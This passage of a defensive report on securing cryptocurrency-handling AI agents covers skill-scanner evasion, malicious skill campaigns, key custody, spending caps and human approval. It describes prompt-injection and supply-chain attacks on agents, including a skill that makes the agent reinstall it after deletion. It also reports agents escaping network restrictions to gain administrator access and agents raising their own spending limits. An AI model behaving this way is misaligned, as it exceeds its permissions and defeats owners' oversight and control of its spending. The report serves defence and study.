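Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a scanner that gives a medium-risk warning to any skill with direct access to money, though they acknowledge that such access isn't malicious in itself. An owner looking for a wallet skill would see this warning on both a good payment skill and a fraudulent one, so it can't help them choose between the two.

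### Malicious skills that passed

Trail of Bits wrote four malicious skills to test the scanners. Between them, the skills got past ClawHub's checks, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners used by the registry skills.sh. Three took less than an hour in total to devise and build, and the fourth took a few hours. A skilled attacker can therefore get past these scanners with little work, though a test of four purpose-built skills doesn't measure how often scanners miss ordinary malware.

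In June 2026, the security company AIR published the results of a similar test with real users. Its skill offered to build web pages but also sent AIR the user's email address, and did nothing else harmful. Every scanner AIR tried marked it safe, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, according to The Hacker News (2026). The maintainers of a popular skill collection accepted it after a few days. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents.

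A scanner can also correctly pass a skill that later becomes dangerous, as in the credential-stealing campaign on skills.sh. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how the attacker copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them under a similar name. The copies were harmless on 5 July, but the attacker added malicious instructions on 11 July. The skills stayed on the registry until 2 August, when the companies hosting them removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

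The same attacker published two related packages on PyPI, the Python software catalogue. Other people caught one within two hours and the other within an hour. Two packages are too few to compare the catalogues in general, but in this case people noticed the danger weeks sooner on a better-established catalogue.

These cases also illustrate three counts that are easy to confuse:

- **Downloads** are copies of the files, some of which never run.
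- **Installations** are copies that someone has added to an agent. The 1.7 million recorded for the Paperclip copies may include several by the same person, and some date from before 11 July, when the skills were still harmless.
- **Agents reached**, as AIR uses the term, are agents that ran the skill and sent back an email address. This comes closer to a count of potential victims, but nobody outside AIR has confirmed the 26,000, and the company was launching its own skill marketplace when it published the figure.

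### Cheap filter or false assurance?

Much of the argument for scanning is that it saves reviewers time. A scanner can be useful even if most of its flags are false, as long as someone reviews the flagged skills. Liu and colleagues' reviewers spent 15 to 30 minutes on each skill in the test set. At that rate, reviewing 10,000 skills would take 2,500 to 5,000 hours. In the 1 percent example, a registry that reviewed only the 661 flagged skills would need about 165 to 330 hours and would still catch 83 of the 100 bad ones.

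Scanners are also good at catching repeated uploads. The ClawHavoc attackers uploaded many near-identical skills. Once a scanner can detect one malicious file, it can block every exact copy with almost no extra effort, so an attacker has to do some work to get each new version through.

Critics object that people will treat a pass as a guarantee. In the 1 percent example, a clean result would reduce the chance that a skill is bad from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent, but only if attackers are no better at avoiding detection than the people who wrote the skills in the test set. An attacker can keep changing a skill and scanning it again until it passes, as Trail of Bits points out, and a clean result is then very little evidence that the skill is safe.

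A pass may also make owners less careful. One of the fake TradingView assistants that Unit 42 found on ClawHub had a "Pass" verdict, despite its ClawHavoc-style false prerequisite. Without the verdict, a cautious trader might have read the instructions and noticed the strange request to paste a command.

ClawHub's review marked 37.8 percent of skills as suspicious at the end of May. Koc and colleagues explain that this label means "review before trusting" and isn't an accusation, but users who see it on more than a third of the skills they consider may soon stop paying attention to it.

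Registries should keep scanning skills, because otherwise known malware will get through. Maria should reject a skill if a scanner recognises malware in it, but a clean scan doesn't give her a good reason to let the skill access her private key.

Trail of Bits goes further and strongly discourages using public registries for agents that do sensitive work. It recommends small collections whose maintainers choose and review each skill. Owners then have fewer skills to choose from, but an agent that pays one supplier a month doesn't need many. Reviewers still have to be careful, since AIR's skill got into a collection with about 36,000 stars.

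### Fixed versions and signed releases

A scan covers only the files the scanner examined. To make sure she runs those same files, Maria can pin the skill, which means installing one exact version and keeping it until she decides to change it. A publisher might replace the files without changing the version number, so a safer pin also records a hash, a short value calculated from the files that changes if anyone alters them.

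If Maria had pinned the harmless Paperclip copy from 5 July, the instructions added on 11 July would not have reached her through an update. But pinning also delays security fixes. If a new version of her payment skill corrects a script that prints her key, she won't get the fix until she installs that version.

A pin also doesn't cover what a skill fetches from elsewhere. If the skill tells the agent to follow a web page, the owner can change that page after the scan, and The Hacker News notes that Anthropic's documentation warns about this. Skills may also install other software without pinning its version, which was the most common weakness in a sample of 1,218 skills that Liu and colleagues studied in detail. For an agent that handles money, Maria should prefer a skill that contains everything it needs.

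A signed release shows where the files came from. The publisher signs the skill, much as a wallet's owner signs a payment, and the user's software checks the signature before installing the skill. This check would detect changes made by a registry or an intermediary on the way to Maria. ClawHub had proposed signing at the end of May but had not yet introduced it, according to Koc and colleagues.

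A signature doesn't show that a skill is safe. The attacker who copied Paperclip's skills could have signed the copies with their own key. Maria's software could have detected the copies only if it already had a record of the real Paperclip's key. Even then, someone who stole that key could sign malicious updates that would pass the signature check.

### Checking updates and removing bad skills

Maria needs to check each update, but she can compare it with the version she already trusts and read only what has changed. For the Paperclip copies, this comparison would have shown new setup instructions for the agent to download and run a program.

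Checking a skill is harder if it changes without a formal update. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys systems that revise their own skills as they gain experience. Such an agent could start with a carefully reviewed payment skill and later rewrite the rule about which address to pay. Li recommends recording where each change came from, checking it before use and keeping earlier versions. A simpler precaution is to stop an agent with a wallet from editing its payment skills.

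Quickly removing a reported malicious skill from the registry protects people who haven't installed it yet. But the skill stays on computers that already have it, as The Next Web points out in its report on the Paperclip copies. Zenity Labs warns that the skill's instructions may also survive in other repositories and catalogues, much as leaked secrets do in forks.

Deleting the skill may not be enough either. Zenity found one that contained directions for the agent to change its standing instructions so that it would reinstall the skill if someone deleted it. So Maria would have to check those instructions and the agent's memory as well as the skills folder.

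If the malicious version's credential-stealing program ran, Zenity Labs advises treating both the agent and the computer as compromised. Maria would then need to replace every credential the program could have read and move her money, as after any leaked key. She should do the same if she can't rule out that the program ran.

Maria may need her own copy of a deleted skill to find out what it could have done. Xiong and Zhang report that a public archive of ClawHub's skill files became inaccessible between March and June, during their study. If Maria saves each version she installs, with its hash and the date, she can later check whether she had the harmless version or the one that steals.

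## Limiting what an agent can sign and spend

Even if every skill Maria installs passes every scan, her agent could still request a payment to the wrong person. She needs limits that work whatever caused the mistake. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several American universities and two security groups, argues for building agents with such limits.

The paper recommends treating the language model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Better training makes a model harder to fool, but the paper expects persistent attackers to get past any defence that exists only inside the model. Software outside the model should therefore check every action against a policy before carrying it out. The natural place to check payments is the signer, because the agent can't make a payment without it.

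### Three ways to contain a model

The paper's first mechanism is to separate instructions from data. Processors can do something similar by marking an area of memory as either data or runnable code, which makes it harder for an attacker to send a program data and have that data run as code. Nobody has found an equally dependable method for language models, which read instructions and data as one stream of text.

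Even perfect separation wouldn't fully protect Maria, because an invoice can contain a false address without any instructions. The paper acknowledges the general problem that an attacker can corrupt the details of an action without giving instructions.

Least privilege, the second mechanism, means giving each component only the permissions its task requires. The maker of a phone app can list those in advance because the app has a fixed purpose, but an agent's task changes with every conversation, so each request must be translated into precise rules. Systems that attempt this usually have a language model write the rules, and nothing checks that they match what the user meant.

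Payments are one of the easier actions to limit. An instruction to pay a particular supplier up to 50 USDC (a dollar stablecoin) a day specifies the asset, recipient, amount and period, and a signer can check all four. An instruction to "invest sensibly" gives the signer almost nothing to check.

The third mechanism, information-flow control, tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go. A system might label an address from an emailed invoice as untrusted and refuse to pay it until Maria confirms it. But a language model mixes its inputs, so for now a safe system has to give the model's output the labels of everything the model has read. Before long, it would treat every payment as untrusted. Payment software can partly avoid this by letting the model choose only a supplier's name, then looking up the address in a list that Maria approved.

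*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies eleven real attacks on agents by the security principles they violated. All eleven involved a failure to control information flow, and at least six also involved excessive permissions. The classification was done in hindsight, so it doesn't show how many of the attacks would have been stopped by mechanisms that enforce these principles. Most of the cases involved leaked data or hijacked software rather than stolen money.

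A single unchecked command can be enough for an attacker. Claude Code required approval before running many commands that could send data to strangers, but it mistakenly exempted one network-testing command. An attacker could plant an instruction that made the agent use that command to send out API keys. A signer that checks transfers but not token allowances has the same kind of gap.

In internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, agents got around their network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. Some critics doubt that outside controls can contain a sufficiently capable model, and they can cite this incident. According to the paper, however, the controls were incomplete because they blocked direct connections but let the download service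 make connections on the agents' behalf.

That diagnosis is fair, although such a gap is easier to find after an incident than before. A wallet has fewer outbound routes to secure than a research cluster, and Maria can limit the damage from a gap she hasn't noticed by keeping less money in the wallet.

### Where to keep the key

At the end of 2025, most MCP servers for cryptocurrency required the owner to give them a private key, according to *Using MCP with Web3* (Delaroche, 2025). Delaroche, who works at Google Cloud, recommends this setup only for tests. The table compares it with five alternatives, some of which overlap.

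| Custody design | Can a thief on the agent's computer copy the key? | Can a manipulated agent still send money? |
|---|---|---|
| Key in the agent's environment | Yes | Yes, up to the whole balance |
| Separate funded wallet | Yes, if the key is on that computer, but only the key to that wallet | Yes, up to that wallet's balance |
| Remote signer | No, but the thief may copy the login token | Yes, within the signer's policy |
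| Protected hardware | No, unless the hardware has a flaw | Yes, if the agent can request signatures |
| Multiparty signing | No, because one share of the key is not enough | Yes, if the other parties sign automatically |
| Agent prepares, owner signs | No, if the owner's wallet is on another device | Only if the owner approves the payment |

A remote signer keeps the key on another computer, often the wallet provider's. Base, the blockchain network started by Coinbase, warns against having an agent create its own key instead, because the key would appear in the conversation.

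Protected hardware is a chip, or an isolated part of one, that uses a key without releasing it. One kind of wallet that MetaMask offers for agents keeps its keys in such hardware on a server, according to MetaMask's *Architecture*.

In multiparty signing, several parties hold shares of a key and sign together without ever assembling the whole key. Circle, which issues USDC, uses two shares for its agent wallets and requires both for every signature. It says the agent never sees either share and Circle can't move the money alone.

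The first column of answers covers key disclosure, and the second covers unauthorised signing. Remote signers, protected hardware and multiparty signing do a lot to prevent key disclosure but very little to prevent unauthorised signing. For example, ElizaOS kept its keys away from the model but still sent funds to a stranger who asked for them.

Only the last design requires a person to approve each payment. Delaroche calls it "fundamentally more secure" for most users, and compares it to a financial adviser who explains a strategy and hands the client the document to sign. It works well for an occasional large trade but is a poor fit for an agent that buys data overnight. Delaroche accepts that agents paying one another will need their own money.

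### Smart accounts and session keys

A smart account is a contract account used as a wallet, so its code can set conditions on each payment. Ethereum's developers have proposed several standards for such accounts, each with a number prefixed ERC or EIP.

ERC-4337 makes smart accounts practical without changing Ethereum itself. The owner's software writes a request called a user operation. According to MetaMask's *Bundler methods (ERC-4337)*, a service called a bundler collects and tests these requests, then submits them through a shared contract. Each smart account's code determines whether the request is accepted.

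EIP-7702, the upgrade that the Binance attackers abused, lets an ordinary account run a contract's code. Maria could use it to add spending rules without moving her money. But the security company Zealynx points out that the account keeps its original private key, so anyone with that key can bypass the new rules. *EIP-7851* (Guo and Consigny, 2024) proposes a way to disable the old key. Some token contracts would still accept permissions signed with the disabled key, because they check those signatures themselves.

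ERC-7710 covers delegations. McPeck, Finlay and colleagues (2024), in *ERC-7710*, propose a common way for a contract account to let another account act for it. Suppose Maria wants her agent to spend up to 50 USDC a day. In MetaMask's version of the design, this takes five steps:

1. Maria sets up a smart account, either by creating a new one or by upgrading her existing account.
2. The agent's software creates a session account with its own key, called a session key. The session account holds no tokens and exists only to request and use permissions.
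3. Maria signs a delegation to the session account and attaches rules, which MetaMask calls caveats. Hers allow only USDC, at most 50 a day, until the end of the month.
4. When the agent wants to pay, it presents the delegation and the proposed payment to a contract called the Delegation Manager.
5. The contract checks that the right account is using the delegation, that Maria's signature is valid and that she hasn't disabled the delegation. It then tests the rules before and after the payment, and cancels everything if any test fails.

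MetaMask's *Delegation* describes the checks in more detail. The blockchain enforces them, so a thief who copies the session key can take only 50 USDC a day until the delegation expires or Maria disables it.

According to MetaMask's *Caveat enforcers*, a delegation with no rules attached by the owner has "infinite and unbounded authority" to do whatever the account can do. Limiting which contracts the agent may call isn't enough, because every USDC payment calls the USDC contract, whoever receives the money. Maria therefore needs a separate rule about recipients.

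An agent can pass its permission on to another agent, but only with the same or tighter limits. If Maria allows her agent to spend 50 USDC, it can let a second agent spend 20 but not 60. Owners should be careful with open delegations. These don't name the account that may use them, so anyone who gets hold of one can spend from it.

In an online discussion of *ERC-8391*, another proposed standard, one participant warns that users may replace a key and wrongly assume that this also removes the delegation.

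### The CoinFello skill

In March 2026, CoinFello released an OpenClaw skill that uses MetaMask's smart accounts and delegations. DefAInt and Capozzalo report in *AI Agents Can Now Transact Via MetaMask Without Accessing Private Keys* that the company's founder used to lead operations at MetaMask.

According to its published instructions, the skill first creates a smart account. On a Mac, a protected chip generates the account's key and never releases it. If Maria asks her agent to send 5 USDC to someone, the skill forwards the request to CoinFello's own agent, which replies with a request for the permission it needs. The skill saves that reply and shows a summary without signing anything. Once someone approves, the Mac's chip signs a delegation for the task, and CoinFello can make the payment.

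This is much safer than keeping a private key in a text file, because Maria's agent never handles the key and CoinFello gets permission for only one task, not the whole account. How safe it is still depends on the details of the setup.

The command for approving a request is in the same toolkit the agent uses. By default, the Mac requires a fingerprint or password each time it signs, and the agent can't easily supply either. But the instructions also offer a helper program that prompts once and then reuses the answer. While the helper is running, a manipulated agent might be able to approve its own request. It would be safer for Maria to leave it off and accept the extra prompts.

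She should also check that the skill is using the protected chip. If it can't find one, it warns the owner and falls back to a key stored in software.

CoinFello advertises that the skill gives the agent an allowance from an existing MetaMask wallet, but in its setup guide it tells owners to send money to the new smart account. Using the separate account is safer because the most a mistake can lose is what the owner has sent there.

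CoinFello also has to translate a request in ordinary language into a precise delegation, a step that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes as unsolved. The blockchain will enforce the delegation exactly as written, even if it names the wrong recipient because of a translation error.

*Use the Smart Accounts Kit with OpenClaw* warns that one of MetaMask's own skills for OpenClaw is an early test version and keeps the agent's private key in a file on the computer. How much a thief could steal with that key would depend on how much money the agent's own account held and what the owner had delegated to the agent.

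### What current agent wallets enforce

Wallet providers advertise "spending limits" and "guardrails", but these cover different things. All the limits in the table except those on delegations depend on the provider's own service.

| Wallet | What it can enforce | Where | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle agent wallet | Caps per payment, day, week and month, and lists of approved or blocked addresses | Circle's service | Existing token allowances, and tokens the caps don't cover |
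| MetaMask server wallet, Guard Mode | A 24-hour limit, and lists of approved networks, addresses and recipients | MetaMask's service | Some signed permissions to take tokens |
| MetaMask server wallet, Beast Mode | Extra approval for transactions that look malicious or risky | MetaMask's service | Any theft that looks like a normal payment |
| Coinbase wallet, through MCP | Caps per call and per session, and payments only to x402 services | Coinbase's service | A worthless service that charges through x402 |
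| Coinbase wallet, command-line version | Caps per payment and per session | Coinbase's service | Payments to strangers within the caps |
| MetaMask delegation | The rules the owner attaches | The blockchain | Anything the rules don't forbid |

Circle applies a limit of 100 USDC a month if the owner hasn't set one, which is much safer than allowing every payment until someone objects, as some wallet skills do. The caps cover only USDC and EURC, Circle's euro stablecoin, so an owner with other tokens also needs a list of approved contracts. Circle recommends setting up both the caps and the list.

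In Guard Mode, MetaMask pauses any payment that exceeds the limit and asks the owner. Beast Mode, which is for experienced users who want fewer interruptions, drops both the 24-hour limit and the approved lists, according to MetaMask's *Trading modes*. Neither mode applies if the owner imports an existing recovery phrase instead of using MetaMask's server wallet, so Maria could choose MetaMask because of Guard Mode, import her old wallet, and end up without it.

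Coinbase's two products differ in whom the agent can pay. Coinbase says the MCP version lets the agent pay for x402 services but not send money to arbitrary addresses, and that only the owner can change the limits. The command-line version, described in Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI*, also lets the agent send money and trade tokens. A cap per session protects the owner only if the agent can't keep starting new sessions. The stablecoin company Eco reports that Coinbase checks an agent's limits on its own servers before signing.

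A limit enforced on the provider's servers is far better than one written in the agent's instructions, which the model might not follow. But the provider can check only the requests it receives, so the limit doesn't apply if money can leave the account some other way.

### How much could Maria lose?

Suppose Maria's business has grown. Her main wallet now holds 10,000 USDC, and her agent needs 40 USDC a day to buy data. An attacker gains control of the agent, and she notices after three days.

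If an agent has the private key to a main wallet holding 10,000 USDC, an attacker who compromises the agent can take all of it in the first few minutes, so discovering the compromise three days later doesn't reduce the loss.

If she has given the agent a separate wallet with 200 USDC, enough for five days, she can lose at most 200 USDC, provided she doesn't refill it before noticing the theft. If the wallet refills to 200 USDC every night, the attacker could empty it on each of the three days and take 600 USDC.

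If the agent spends from the main wallet but the signer enforces a cap of 50 USDC a day, the most she can lose is 150:

$$\text{largest loss} = \min(\text{balance},\ \text{daily cap} \times \text{days until detection}) = \min(10{,}000,\ 50 \times 3) = 150$$

The calculation is for a cap that applies to any 24-hour period, as MetaMask's does. If a cap resets at midnight, a 72-hour theft that starts late on Monday spans four calendar days, so the attacker could take 200.

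To steal the full 50 USDC a day, the attacker would also have to take the money meant for the supplier, risking an early complaint about the missed payment. If the agent still pays the supplier its usual 40 USDC, only 10 a day is left to steal, or 30 in three days.

| Arrangement | Largest loss if Maria notices after 3 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Private key to the main wallet | 10,000 USDC | 10,000 USDC |
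| Separate wallet holding 200, no refills | 200 USDC | 200 USDC |
| Main wallet with a cap of 50 a day | 150 USDC | 1,500 USDC |
| Separate wallet holding 200, with the same cap | 150 USDC | 200 USDC |
| Main wallet with the cap, but a way around it | 10,000 USDC | 10,000 USDC |

Maria would lose less with the cap than with the separate wallet after three days of theft, but more after four. The cap only slows a theft, so it depends on someone noticing. If she uses both, her loss is limited to the smaller of the two amounts.

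### How a cap fails

The outcome in the last row of the table can happen in at least two ways. In the first, Maria once gave an exchange contract an unlimited token allowance for USDC, so an attacker who finds a flaw in that contract can take all 10,000 USDC without involving her signer. Circle says its policies do not cancel existing allowances or check payments that use them.

Circle counts a new allowance at its full amount when the agent requests it, so under a cap of 50 USDC, the agent couldn't grant an unlimited one through Circle. According to MetaMask's *Outflow policy*, MetaMask's limit doesn't yet count certain signed permissions, including those for Permit2, a contract that can move a user's tokens once the user has signed a message. The message isn't a transaction, so no money leaves the wallet when the agent signs it.

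The second way is for the attacker to raise the cap. If the agent can raise its own limit from 50 to 10,000 USDC, the limit delays the attacker by only a minute or two. The person or device that can change the policy therefore needs at least as much protection as the key. Cobo, another wallet provider, fixes the limits in each agreement once it takes effect, so an attacker would need a new agreement to get higher limits.

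Both failures would cost Maria at most 200 USDC if the agent had its own wallet and she kept her other money elsewhere. A small balance is the only limit here that still works when the rules have a gap, so it is the best place to start, even for an owner who also plans to use a sophisticated policy.

### Approval the agent can't give itself

Maria can't write a rule for every situation, so some payments will need her approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for an approval to protect her: an attacker who controls the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and it must apply only to the exact action that follows. European rules for online payments already have a similar requirement that each approval code be tied to an amount and a payee that the customer can see.

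To meet the second condition, Maria has to see what the transaction will do rather than rely on the agent's description. A manipulated agent might describe a payment as "40 USDC to the data supplier" while asking her to sign an unlimited token allowance for a stranger. Trusted software should generate a summary from the transaction itself, showing the asset, the amount, every recipient and any lasting permission.

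Kodathala and colleagues used 15 current language models as approvers. Having trusted software write the summary from the action raised the share of attacks the models caught from 30 to 98 percent. The models also refused 16 percent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The study had no human participants, so it can't show how often a tired person would spot an attack.

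The signer also has to carry out exactly the action Maria approved. Kodathala and colleagues examined existing software for running agents and could test this in eight cases. In four of them, the action could be changed after approval.

The first condition is easy to break by accident. In *I-HITL*, researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that agents sometimes raise their own spending limits if they can reach the approval channel. Circle emails a code when someone logs in to an agent wallet or changes its policy, and warns in its login guide, "Never give an AI agent unrestricted access to your email account." Anyone who can read the inbox can use the code to log in and rewrite the spending rules.

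This is awkward for Maria, whose agent reads her email to find invoices. She could register the wallet under a second email address that the agent can't open, or have suppliers send invoices to a mailbox that receives nothing else. With MetaMask, she can choose a sign-in method that sends approval requests to the phone app instead of her inbox.

A separate device also helps if an attacker controls the whole computer, because malware there could change what the screen shows or click "approve" itself. *I-HITL* includes a proof that approval can't be secure in that situation without some trusted device outside the agent's control. The device also has to prove that it created the key it uses to approve.

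Kodathala and colleagues found no measurable benefit from a second device over a trusted confirmation window on the same computer. A trusted window works as long as the attacker controls only the agent, but a second device matters if the attacker also controls the computer. An owner who runs strangers' skills without a sandbox should plan for an attacker who controls both.

### The price of interruptions

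If Maria approved every purchase, she would see one request a day for her 40 USDC of data. Buying the same data in one-cent pieces would raise that to 4,000 requests a day, more than anyone would keep reading.

An attacker can also cause fatigue deliberately by sending many approval requests. In tests with a simulated human approver, this worked about half the time even against Kodathala and colleagues' defence, which limited the number of requests. Requiring more approvals can therefore make an owner less safe.

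Maria's attention is better used if routine payments go through automatically and she reviews only the exceptions. With one approved supplier and a cap of 50 USDC a day, she would get a request from the signer only if the supplier changed its address or raised its price above the cap. She might see two or three requests a year, each unusual enough to justify a phone call to the supplier.

Strict rules will sometimes block a payment she wants. If the price rises to 55 USDC while she's asleep, she'll have no new data until morning, which is a nuisance for a small research business. But if an agent manages a loan, a payment blocked during a market crash might cost the owner the collateral. That owner could give the agent a separate permission, with a higher cap, to add money to that one loan, and keep strict rules for everything else.

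Limits can also be too low for legitimate trading. MetaMask counts every token swap toward the daily limit, so swapping $10 of USDC for ether and then that ether for a third token uses $20 of it. An active trader will either need a higher limit or be tempted to switch to Beast Mode. Raising the limit is the better choice because it leaves the list of approved recipients in place.

Gong argues that financial agents become more valuable as people can safely delegate more to them, which is different from giving them as much freedom as possible. Maria's agent, for example, has no use for the ability to send 10,000 USDC to a stranger, so she loses very little by removing it. Restrictions are harder to justify for a trading agent because each one causes missed trades.

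### A checklist for owners

The order matters, because the early steps limit the damage if a later one fails.

1. **Open a separate account for the agent.** Put in a few days' spending and refill it by hand. Keep savings in an account with a different recovery phrase.
2. **Take the key away from the agent.** Use a remote signer or protected hardware, and remove every other private key and recovery phrase from the agent's computer.
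3. **Cancel old permissions.** Look for token allowances and delegations on the account, including any that an earlier key signed.
4. **Approve recipients by name.** List the addresses and contracts the agent needs. Confirm each new address with the supplier through a channel the agent doesn't use.
5. **Set caps just above normal spending.** Cover every token in the account, and include new allowances as well as transfers.
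6. **Protect the right to change the rules.** Keep login codes and approval links out of any inbox, chat or browser session that the agent can reach.
7. **Approve exceptions on another device.** Read the amount, the recipient and any lasting permission in the wallet's own summary, and reject anything that only the agent's explanation makes sense of.
8. **Test the limits.** Try a small payment to an address that isn't on the list and make sure the signer stops it. Circle's policies don't work on test networks, so this needs a little real money.
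9. **Set up alerts that don't depend on the agent.** Have the wallet provider or a blockchain monitoring service report every payment, and check the account at least once a day.
10. **Practise the shutdown.** Stop the agent, cancel its login tokens, revoke its delegations and allowances on the blockchain, and move the remaining money to a new account. If a key may have leaked, move the money as soon as the agent has stopped.
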